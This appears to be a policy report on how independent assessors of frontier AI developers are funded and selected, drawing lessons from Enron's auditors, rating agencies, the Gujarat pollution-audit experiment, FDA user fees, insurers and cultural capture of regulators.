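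The second result directly supports the model of future fees, because it shows customers leaving after an adverse report when they had an alternative. The evidence on garages is observational, since nobody assigned motorists to garages at random, whereas researchers did randomly assign pollution auditors in an experiment in Gujarat, India. But a garage owner gains little from passing one dirty car except the customer's next visit, so it is hard to find another motive.

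A reputation for strictness can attract clients to an accounting firm. Investors may refuse to lend to a company, or may charge it more, if they distrust its auditor, so a company with sound accounts has reason to hire a strict one. Motorists have no similar reason to choose a strict garage, because they get the same sticker from a lenient one. A lenient garage that is exposed might not lose any customers, and could even gain some, unless the state takes away its licence.

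An AI developer could be in either position. If insurers charge more when they distrust an auditor, or large customers refuse its reports, developers will want an auditor with a good reputation. If the law only requires a certificate from any licensed auditor, developers will have the same incentive as motorists.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron collapsed in December 2001, after admitting that it had overstated its profits for several years. These fees became the best-known argument against letting auditors sell other services to their audit clients. An auditor that sells both has more income to lose if the client leaves, and may also have to judge arrangements on which its own colleagues advised.

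In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and whether the size of the fees would make Andersen look less independent. According to an internal email about the meeting, they thought the fees might reach $100 million a year. They decided to keep the client. Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting expert, had objected to some of Enron's practices. The following month, after Enron complained about him, Andersen stopped him from advising on the account.

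By DeAngelo's reasoning, Andersen should have resisted Enron, because Enron's $52 million in fees was only about half a percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion, and the firm stood to lose the rest. Clients left during 2002, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and it stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

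One explanation is that the people who dealt with Enron didn't personally bear the whole firm's losses, as the model assumes they would. Reynolds and Francis describe how local offices of the big accounting firms signed up clients, ran the audits and issued the reports. In their 1996 data, each firm's largest client made up less than 0.2 percent of the sales the firm audited nationally, but an average client made up around 8 percent of the sales its local office audited. Losing a large client could mean staff cuts and lower pay for the partners in that office. A buyer who wants to know how much an auditor depends on a client should therefore ask about the team or office that does the work, as well as the firm.

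Enron shows that an auditor with a large reputation to lose can still do a bad audit. But it is a single case, which investigators chose to examine because it went wrong, so it can't tell us how often consulting fees make auditors lenient. Congress restricted auditors from consulting for the companies they audit in its 2002 reforms, before that question was settled.

### Studies that found no leniency

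Several studies of American auditors looked for an effect of fees and found none. Most used "going concern" warnings, in which an auditor states substantial doubt that a company can stay in business for another year. Companies dislike these warnings, and earlier research cited by Reynolds and Francis found that companies change auditors more often after receiving one.

Reynolds and Francis studied 2,439 American companies that had made a loss or had negative cash flow, audited by 402 offices of the five largest accounting firms. About 9 percent of the companies received a warning. After allowing for financial condition, an office's more important clients were more likely to receive one, the opposite of what would be expected if dependence on fees made auditors lenient. Auditors also allowed larger clients less discretion in accounting estimates that companies can use to make their profits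 look better. Reynolds and Francis concluded that auditors were protecting themselves, because a failed audit of a large company leads to bigger lawsuits and more publicity.

Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K.R. Subramanyam reached a similar result about consulting in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002). Among financially distressed companies, they found no significant link between an auditor's willingness to issue a warning and its fees for non-audit services, its audit fees or its total fees.

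These findings are serious evidence against the simple view that whoever pays gets the report they want. Francis sent his paper to the Securities and Exchange Commission in September 2000 to argue that the evidence didn't support one of the reasons given for a proposed ban on consulting. He held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the five firms in his study. This is a reason to look for independent confirmation, which DeFond and his colleagues partly supply.

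The studies have two limits that matter for AI. First, Reynolds and Francis assumed that auditors report objectively on their smaller clients, and tested whether they treat larger ones differently. This comparison would miss auditors being slightly too lenient with all clients. Second, going concern warnings are the part of an audit where a false clean report is easiest to expose. If a company goes bankrupt six months after its auditor expressed no doubts, the mistake is public and investors sue. A client close to bankruptcy also can't promise many years of future fees. In the formula, $q$ is high and $V$ is low, so even an auditor who cared only about money would often issue the warning.

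A false clean report on an AI model, like a wrong threshold decision by a developer's own staff, could go unexposed for years. Reynolds and Francis's explanation also relied heavily on fear of lawsuits. An accounting firm that approves false accounts can expect investors to sue, but it isn't clear who could sue an AI assessor for an overoptimistic report, or for how much.

### Who pays the assessors of AI developers

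According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers compensation to all of its outside assessors, though some decline it. Compensation can be direct payment, API credits (free use of OpenAI's models through its programming interface), or both. OpenAI promises that no payment depends on the results. In its 2025 answers to the Future of Life Institute, it also confirmed that it had sometimes paid "private consultants" and that payment did not depend on their findings.

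A promise that the fee won't depend on the findings rules out the crudest form of influence, and an assessor should insist on it. But the company still decides whether to give the assessor the next contract, which is what matters in DeAngelo's analysis. Andersen knew what Enron wanted without a fee that depended on a clean report.

The four assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026 have different terms:

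| Assessor | Money from OpenAI | Other support from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | None for the pilot | Computing power, devices and workspace |
| METR | None, under its general policy on risk assessments | Access to models and free use of them |
| Apollo Research | No terms in ITPro's account of the agreements | Tools and computing power |
| Goodfire | No terms in ITPro's account of the agreements | Access to internal models |

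Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest payment terms. Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the six-week pilot, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. METR, which relies on donors, accepts no compensation for its risk assessments as a general policy, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It does accept access and tokens (the units of text by which developers charge for their models) from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

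ITPro describes each assessor's task but gives no payment terms for Apollo or Goodfire. Zvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is right, Goodfire gave up an enormous sum to stay independent, which counts in its favour. But the prospect of a sale at that price would create a far bigger conflict of interest than any testing fee, so an assessor's contract should rule out a sale to the company it assesses for some years after the work ends.

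An assessor that refuses a developer's money still depends on the developer for access. Free use of a model saves the assessor money. Access to unreleased models is worth more, because the assessor can't buy it elsewhere and needs it to produce the reports that sustain its reputation and donations. In the formula, $V$ can stand for the value of being invited back. Transluce will finish its pilot before the terms are settled for a second assessment, with broader and deeper access, in early 2027. During the pilot, OpenAI also decides whether to grant each request for more access.

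Transluce has the right to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. This discourages OpenAI from reducing Transluce's access in response to an unwelcome finding, because outsiders could see it happen. METR is protected in another way, because it sometimes evaluates models after release without the developer's involvement, as it did with two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. A developer can't stop these evaluations by refusing to cooperate, but they cover only what the public can use.

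Some assessors are private companies that sell their services to AI developers. One of them, Irregular, tests models for hacking risks, and in 2025 it raised $80 million from investors who will expect a return. In 2026 ITPro reported in a headline that Irregular was the source of the "misconfigurations" that led to AI incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The case shows how a firm can both assess a developer and supply the tests that went wrong, which would make it a poor choice to investigate the failures. It isn't evidence that Irregular went easy on anyone.

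The White House Accord calls for independent assessments, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She wants assessors to disclose relevant commercial relationships before they start. Her company sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but disclosure takes little effort, and the next case shows why it matters.

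### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems. The best models of the time solved fewer than 2 percent of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 percent. Around the same time, Epoch revised its paper on the benchmark to acknowledge OpenAI's support. Until then the public hadn't known that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

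OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and their solutions, though Epoch was preparing a separate set that OpenAI couldn't see. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to tell people, especially the mathematicians who wrote the problems. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

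No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke this agreement or that Epoch skewed a result to please it. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it published a score of about 10 percent, far below OpenAI's figure. OpenAI had probably tested a different version of the model with more computing power, so the difference doesn't prove that its figure was false. But Epoch is unlikely to have published the lower score if it wanted to flatter its funder.

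The secrecy still did harm. Readers in December couldn't adjust their trust in the benchmark for a conflict of interest they didn't know about, and some of the mathematicians might have refused to take part had they known. Once the funding came out, sceptics had reason to doubt a result that may have been sound. Epoch could have avoided much of this by refusing a confidentiality clause that covered the existence of the funding. Assessors should still watch for such clauses, because the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 class the terms of the agreement as confidential.

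### A market with a handful of clients

Few companies build frontier models, so an assessor that specialises in these models can have only a few large clients. Suppose five developers each provide a fifth of an assessor's income. With the figures from the earlier example, honesty is profitable only if the chance of exposure is above 40 percent, compared with 8 percent for an auditor with 20 other clients. Reynolds and Francis mention an Australian guideline that no client should regularly provide more than about 15 percent of an audit office's fees. To meet this guideline, an assessor would need at least seven equal clients, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it.

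The rating agencies faced similar concentration before the financial crisis. In a 2008 examination, Securities and Exchange Commission staff found that 12 arrangers, mostly investment banks, accounted for 80 percent of a sample of subprime mortgage deals. An agency that annoyed one arranger risked losing many future deals, while one that annoyed a corporate bond issuer usually risked only that issuer's business.

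Bova et al. also found that government rewards for good auditing became less effective when they reduced the number of AI companies in their model from 50 to around 10, while a similar reduction in the number of auditors made no difference. The model doesn't include an auditor's fear of losing a particular client, so that pressure would add to the effect they found.

Concentration has some advantages for the assessor. A mistake about OpenAI or Anthropic would attract far more attention than one about an unknown company, and Reynolds and Francis found that auditors were stricter where they had more to fear from publicity. Assessors are also scarce, so if METR publicly ended its work with a developer over a disputed finding, the developer would struggle to find an equally respected replacement. A small specialist with a strong reputation and no fees to lose may therefore resist pressure better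 than the formula suggests. A commercial firm that also hopes to sell the developer other services is less able to resist.

Several new or proposed laws would increase demand for audits but let developers choose and pay the auditor. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law, SB 315, that will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, LawAI objects that developers would typically select and pay independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check AI developers. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to retain an IVO, and Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five.

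Supporters of IVOs expect competition among them to produce better technical standards than a government agency could write. That could happen if IVOs compete to convince insurers, customers and regulators, but the evidence from Fitch's growth and New York's garages suggests that competing mainly for developers' business would lower standards. Connecticut could learn early in its pilot which is happening by recording how often each IVO refuses a certificate and whether the developers it refuses then go to another IVO.

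## Other ways to choose and pay auditors

The best evidence on what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their auditors comes from an experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They gave about half of a group of factories a new kind of audit and left the rest with the old one.

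### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. An audit firm visits three times a year, measures the pollution in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the regulator. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. But the factories hired and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone checked their work. Factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably reporting measurements they had never taken.

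The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A random draw left 240 of them with the old arrangement and gave the other 233 a new one with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges that never competed for these audits repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later. These repeats are the original "back-checks".
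4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories under the old arrangement, whose auditors didn't know this might happen. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements at the same factories.

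| | Factory picks and pays | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap, a measure of false reports of compliance | 29 points | 5 points |
| Readings of airborne particles just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Readings of airborne particles just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

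Under the old arrangement, auditors reported nearly three-quarters of the particle readings as falling in a narrow band just below the limit. Back-checks showed that the true readings were spread widely and more than half were over the limit. These results rule out the possibility that factories aimed for that band to save money, or that a captured regulator set the limit at a level they could just meet.

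The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two arrangements and found a similar improvement when the factory couldn't dismiss the auditor, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

Factories under the new arrangement also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other factories', and the dirtiest ones had reduced their pollution the most. Factories had reason to fear an honest report because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them during the year before the study.

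Because each factory got the whole package, the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. Without back-checks, a factory could still bribe an auditor who was paid a higher fee. With back-checks but no random assignment, an auditor would still gain customers by being known as lenient. If the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling, even an assigned auditor would be tempted to invent readings. They also offer some evidence from outside the random comparison that the accuracy bonuses helped on their own.

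In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment of auditors across the state, according to J-PAL, the research network that Duflo helped to found. Experiments rarely lead to statewide policy, but the original results don't show how well random assignment works without the other parts of the experiment. The old rules are a warning against relying on any single safeguard. They limited an auditor to three years with each factory, as reformers often recommend in other industries, but did not prevent false reports.

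For an AI model, a back-check could mean rerunning a random fifth of an assessor's tests on a saved copy of the same model. If the assessor had invented ten results, there would be about an 89 percent chance ($1-0.8^{10}$) that at least one of those tests would be rerun. This works for measurements, such as how often a model completes a hacking task, but less well for judgements, such as whether a safety framework is adequate, because two honest assessors may disagree and there is no true reading to compare their answers with.

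### Auditors assigned by a regulator

In 2010 the United States came close to assigning credit rating agencies to issuers instead of letting issuers choose them. Senator Al Franken proposed an amendment to create a board, under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that would assign an agency to rate each new structured security, such as a bundle of mortgages. The issuer would still pay for the rating. The board could use a lottery or send more work to agencies with better records. The issuer could also buy ratings from other agencies after getting the assigned one. The Senate adopted the amendment by 64 votes to 35.

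Negotiators from the House and Senate then replaced it with a study. The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required the SEC to examine the idea and then set up an assignment system if it thought one "necessary or appropriate". The SEC's staff published the study in December 2012 and recommended a round table. The commission held one in May 2013 but never wrote a rule to create the system.

Opponents reasonably objected that a rating agency with guaranteed work has less reason to improve, and that investors might think the government had approved an assigned rating. But the SEC never tested whether these problems would outweigh the benefits. The law allowed it to put off the decision indefinitely, which suited the agencies with the most business to lose. Three years after the Senate vote, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the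 incentives of third-party auditors. A legislature that wants assigned auditors for AI should set a date for assignment to begin unless the regulator publishes a better system first.

British financial regulators have a similar power. The Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside review of a bank, appoint the reviewer itself and charge the bank for it. It often lets the bank hire the reviewer instead, subject to the regulator's approval, and it uses these reviews to examine particular concerns rather than as yearly audits. Still, they show that a company can pay for an audit without choosing the auditor.

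In the formula from the previous section, random assignment brings $a$, the amount by which an adverse report raises the chance of losing the client, close to zero. Even a small chance of exposure then makes honest reporting more profitable than dishonest reporting. But the auditor now depends on the body that assigns audits. If developers captured that body, they could influence every auditor at once.

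AI also has far fewer auditors to choose from than Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all trained to take the same measurements. A lottery among today's AI assessors might assign a specialist in hacking to judge whether a model deceives its developer. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) suggests a pool of auditors matched to audits by expertise. Matching leaves the regulator some discretion, so the regulator should publish its reasons for each choice. A developer should be able to object to an assessor, for instance because it works for a competitor, but not to request a particular replacement.

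### Levies on the whole industry

A levy takes money from every company under a fixed rule, so a company can't stop paying because it dislikes a finding. American drug companies have paid one since 1992, when Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act to speed up drug reviews that had often taken two years or more. A company pays the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review a new drug, whether or not the agency approves it. Industry fees now cover about two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs.

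In return for the money, the FDA agreed to deadlines, currently about ten months for most new drugs and six for urgent ones. The law expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its targets with the industry. No company can choose a lenient reviewer, but the industry as a whole regularly influences how fast the reviewers work.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a review deadline had about 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal, compared with drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate was imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 28. FDA staff also disputed some of the data. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and other colleagues, again found more safety problems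 among drugs approved just before a deadline.

Faster reviews also save lives. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that earlier access to drugs under the fee law had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. By their most pessimistic estimate, drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of about 56,000 years of life. The fees may therefore have done much more good than harm. The harm Carpenter found comes from the deadlines, which Congress could have separated from the fees.

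An AI developer with a launch date has the same interest in a quick review as a drug company. A levy for AI should therefore have no expiry date, and the law should keep its rate out of any negotiation over review speed. If developers need protection from indefinite delay, the law can set a deadline that the reviewer may extend by publishing a reason.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund to which companies would contribute 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million from each of the top companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and use it to choose and pay the assessors. But under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, would convene the founding members and provide the first money. Companies would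 also have no obligation to keep contributing, so a developer that resented a report could leave. A tax authority could collect the same contributions without letting developers opt out.

A levy of 0.1 percent of revenue would raise nearly $70 million a year from OpenAI and more than $65 million from Anthropic, if their reported annualised revenues hold. Both revenue figures are weakly sourced. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relies on unnamed sources, and Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) relies on one. Sherwood News (2026) attributes an older figure for OpenAI to its chief financial officer. All three figures are annualised, which means they project recent income over a whole year.

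| Annualised revenue | Who supplied the figure | Levy of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025: over $20 billion | Its chief financial officer | $20 million |
| OpenAI, September 2026: about $70 billion | Unnamed sources | $70 million |
| Anthropic, July 2026: over $65 billion | One unnamed source | $65 million |

On the 2026 figures, the two companies would pay $135 million a year. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a machine-written summary in a nonprofit directory, puts METR's 2025 operating budget at $8.2 million. The UK AI Security Institute spends about $80 million a year, based on the Associated Press's comparison of its budget with its American counterpart's. The levy would therefore be enough to fund the British institute and six organisations of METR's 2025 size. If the companies' real revenues were half those reported, it would still raise over $65 million.

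The law would have to define which revenue counts. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, took in $350 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. A levy on all of it would raise $350 million, more than twice as much as OpenAI and Anthropic would pay together. A levy on AI revenue alone would be fairer, but it would give Alphabet a reason to classify AI revenue as something else.

Charging a percentage of revenue also avoids a fixed audit fee that only large companies can afford. A start-up with revenue of $2 million would owe $2,000. The overseer would still have a small financial interest in the industry's growth. If a bad finding delayed a product and cut OpenAI's revenue by a tenth, the fund would lose $7 million, or about 5 percent of its income. By comparison, an assessor with five equal clients loses a fifth of its income when one of them leaves.

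### Insurers as paymasters

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has its own reason to inspect. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association grew into the inspection companies now known as TÜV. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began inspecting and insuring boilers in the United States in 1866. Many American states still accept a boiler inspection by an insurer's qualified engineer instead of one by state staff.

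Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, cite a fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin helped found in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged its customers to build with brick and spread methods of fire prevention. Dattani and Kvist co-founded a company that insures AI agents, so they stand to gain if others accept their argument.

An inspector first funded by insurers can later come to depend on the companies it inspects. Fire insurers paid for the early work of Underwriters Laboratories, which an electrical engineer founded in Chicago in 1894 to test whether electrical goods were likely to start fires. Later, its income came mainly from the manufacturers whose products it tested. It still had more reason to be strict than New York's emissions garages, because insurers and building inspectors relied on its label and could stop doing so.

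LawAI proposes that governments require AI developers to buy liability insurance instead of letting them hire their own verification organisations. An insurer that accepted a careless assessment would risk its own capital. This would partly solve the problem, described in the previous section, that nobody may be able to sue an assessor for an overoptimistic report.

An insurer's incentive to pay for audits is limited by how much it could lose. Suppose an audit costs $c$ and reduces the chance of a disaster by $d$. If the disaster would do harm $H$ and the insurer would have to pay at most $L$, the audit is worth its cost to the public when $c < dH$, but to the insurer only when $c < dL$. For example, if an audit lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points and the policy pays out at most $1 billion, the audit is worth up to $100 million to the public and up to $1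 million to the insurer.

Private insurers are unlikely to offer a policy large enough to close that gap. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop, modelled on the law that limits the liability of American nuclear operators, for catastrophic AI losses that the private market can't absorb. A backstop might persuade insurers to enter the market, but it would fix $L$ at a level well below the worst case. Insurance is therefore a better way to pay for checks against moderate, frequent harms such as data breaches than for checks against catastrophes.

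Insurers also lack the records they need to set a price. A boiler insurer could learn from thousands of similar boilers, but there are few frontier developers and their models change every few months. CSIS wants the US government to start by building a database of AI incidents, because the other CSIS recommendations depend on that information. In the meantime, many insurers are trying to avoid the risk. A body that drafts standard insurance forms introduced new AI exclusions in January 2026, according to Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*. Google has arranged AI cover for its cloud customers with Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re, but such arrangements are still exceptions.

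A developer forced to buy insurance could also shop for the insurer that asked the fewest questions, or set up its own insurance subsidiary. A mandate would have to ban such subsidiaries and set a minimum standard of inspection. It should also require insurers to report serious findings to the regulator, because an insurer that discovers a danger can protect itself by raising the premium or cancelling the policy without telling anyone else.

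### Public budgets

Governments can pay for tests entirely out of taxes, as Britain does with the AI Security Institute, so that no developer can end the institute's funding by refusing to renew a contract. The institute also has a wider public duty than an insurer, since it can study harms for which no company would be liable.

Britain's AI Security Institute depends on ministers, who may want other things from the companies it tests. In February 2025 the government changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" and, on the same day, announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services. A government that hopes for investment or better services from a developer has a reason to avoid a public quarrel with it, though the agreement isn't evidence that the institute went easy on Anthropic's models. Government funding can also be too small, as it has been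 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

A legislature can give a public tester more protection by fixing its budget for several years and funding it with a levy it receives directly. The tester's head should have a fixed term and the right to publish without a minister's consent. These measures don't solve the problem of access, because a developer can still refuse to give the tester its next model.

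Public money also pays for some private assessment. METR lists the AI Security Institute among its donors and has a contract to advise the European AI Office on risks from loss of control. Small payments like these bring in expertise that governments don't have, but they also make METR a poor choice to judge the performance of either body.

### Donations

METR gets most of its income from foundations and individuals. It refuses money from developers but accepts free use of their models. METR's *Why donate?* also rules out donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction.

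This is stricter than METR's earlier policy. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that the organisation was open to gifts from developers' staff, other than senior decision-makers, as long as the gifts made up less than half of its funding. She listed this among the ways METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". The change removed an obvious conflict, but it must have cost METR some donations, because people who work at AI companies are among the most likely to be both rich and interested in AI risk.

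Philanthropic funding can grow quickly when donors become worried. According to Impala, METR's total revenue in 2025 was $13.6 million. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports that METR then announced $71 million in new commitments over six months of 2026. Protos doubles this to $142 million a year, but that is not a reliable estimate of METR's annual budget, because donors often spread a commitment over several years and may not repeat it.

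Hiring may now limit METR more than money does. In September 2026, Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reported Barnes as saying that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising. Developers compete for the same people and can offer far more. A fund receiving $135 million a year from a new levy would face the same shortage, so it would probably spend much of the money on salaries and training at first.

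Donors can also stop giving, or give only for work that interests them. This matters most when one donor supplies much of the money. Epoch AI's *Funders* records $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026, after $8.5 million in April 2025. Impala reports that no single source supplied half or more of METR's revenue, but this is a weak assurance because the Australian guideline for audit firms puts the limit for one client at about 15 percent.

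A donor to an auditor may also hold shares in a developer. In September 2026 a Substack author alleged that METR indirectly depended on the Anthropic shares of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Protos reported the claim but had not checked it. Protos also cites Forbes reporting that Moskovitz and his wife moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. Moskovitz says they get no personal benefit from the stake, and the head of Coefficient Giving, which Moskovitz helps to fund, says the shares did not go to that organization. None of this shows that any donor influenced METR's findings.

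METR could answer such questions more easily if it published how much each donor gave. Its website names many donors without amounts, while Epoch lists every donation of $70,000 or more with its date. METR's donation page also doesn't mention gifts from outside investors in AI companies. An insurer or journalist who relies on a donation-funded assessor should ask how large its biggest gifts are and whether those donors own part of a developer, though donors' views can matter as much as their shares.

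### When a public body should do the work itself

Whether the auditor should be a private body is a separate question from who pays. To help answer it, Stein and colleagues studied nine American auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, nuclear cybersecurity, company accounts and medical software. They divided an audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it, and noted whether public or private bodies did each part.

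They propose three steps for deciding who should carry out an audit. The first is to judge how critical the audit is, which depends on how much harm outsiders could suffer, how uncertain the risk is, how much it costs to check the company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. The higher these are, the stronger the case for a public body or an auditor it appoints. The second step, which applies mainly to less critical work, is to identify who has the staff, skill and access to do it efficiently, or could develop them. The last is to assign each part of the audit accordingly.

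Among the nine regimes, public bodies were heavily involved in all three parts of aircraft certification. For radio equipment, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, and public bodies only judged the auditors. Public bodies were also more involved in industries with few companies, and frontier AI is one such industry.

For AI, Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internal workings. A mistake in these tests could hurt many people, and a leak could help someone steal the model. Private firms under public supervision could check a developer's management processes and security, or test a model from the outside by studying its answers to set tasks. Stein and colleagues want a mix of public money and industry fees to pay for both the public and the private work.

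This is a sensible way to divide the work, but the evidence for it is limited. Stein and colleagues recorded who audits each industry and did not measure how well the arrangement works. Public bodies may dominate an industry because of history or an old scandal. The body formally responsible can also leave much of the work to others, as the FAA did when it left most of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing.

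ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), a proposal from an American advocacy group, would give the government a larger role. From the start, officials would test every covered developer's models and inspect its practices. They would judge both whether the developer's safety framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it. Accredited private verifiers might later add to this work, but only the government could impose binding consequences. A developer would gain little by finding a lenient verifier, because the government would still examine the developer itself.

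That would take many more people than governments now employ for this work. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU could need hundreds of staff. At an assumed full cost of $300,000 each, 300 people would cost $90 million a year, nine times the American centre's present budget. The 0.1 percent levy on OpenAI and Anthropic would cover this if the reported revenues are right. Until a government has hired those people, it would do better to examine a few critical AI abilities thoroughly and leave management checks to private auditors than to take responsibility for examinations it can't carry out.

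## Auditors' careers, shareholdings and shared outlook

An auditor who refuses a company's money may still hope to work there, own its shares, or have come to see its business much as its managers do. Sharing the managers' view can lead to cultural capture, which is influence through shared outlook, status and relationships rather than payment or threats.

### How overseers come to think like the industry

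The law professor James Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, used the idea to help explain why American regulators relaxed so many rules on banks before the crisis that began in 2007. He thought that the industry had partly convinced them that deregulation was good for the public. He described three ways an industry can shape such beliefs besides argument and evidence:

- **Identity:** regulators trust people they see as members of their own group.
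- **Status:** they defer to people they regard as richer, cleverer or more important.
- **Relationships:** they favour the views of people in their social networks.

A regulator might feel the effect of all three when meeting a bank's lawyer who went to the same law school, earns several times as much and has children in the same class as the regulator's.

Under cultural capture, a regulator's response to an argument depends partly on who makes it and how the regulator sees their own job. A regulator persuaded by the argument alone would have accepted it from a consumer group too. Kwak's example is a federal agency's decision to class credit card late fees as interest, which freed national banks from most states' limits on those fees. Supporters could argue that this would make credit cheaper overall. A regulator who identifies as a steward of efficient markets would accept that argument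 more readily than one who identifies as a defender of ordinary borrowers, even if both want borrowers to be better off. An AI assessor could test itself for this by removing the names from a developer's written case and showing it to a colleague who has never met the developer's staff.

The psychological evidence is good, but most of it comes from experiments with small stakes. In one study that Kwak cites, trainee Swiss officers trusted members of their own platoon more, even though the army had formed the platoons at random. In another, players offered more money to people labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were effectively random. It's much harder to show that such feelings changed a regulator's decision, and Kwak concedes that this will usually be impossible to prove, because a belief always has several possible explanations.

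He does give an anecdote from 2010, when staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution. An executive there introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, and said they were from the institution's regular regulator, the kind of agency that keeps staff on site at large banks.

Embedded AI assessors will work in similar conditions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR's six-member team at Anthropic has office space there and company hardware. The team should learn far more there than it could from outside, but its members will also get to know the people whose work they are judging.

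### When a future job makes an overseer softer or tougher

Rating analysts often leave to work for companies they have rated. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. They found that the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but not the ratings of other companies they covered, so general leniency doesn't explain the inflation. The future employers' ratings also became less informative about credit, by market measures. They should have stayed at least as informative if the analysts had raised them, and wanted to join the companies, because they knew something good about them.

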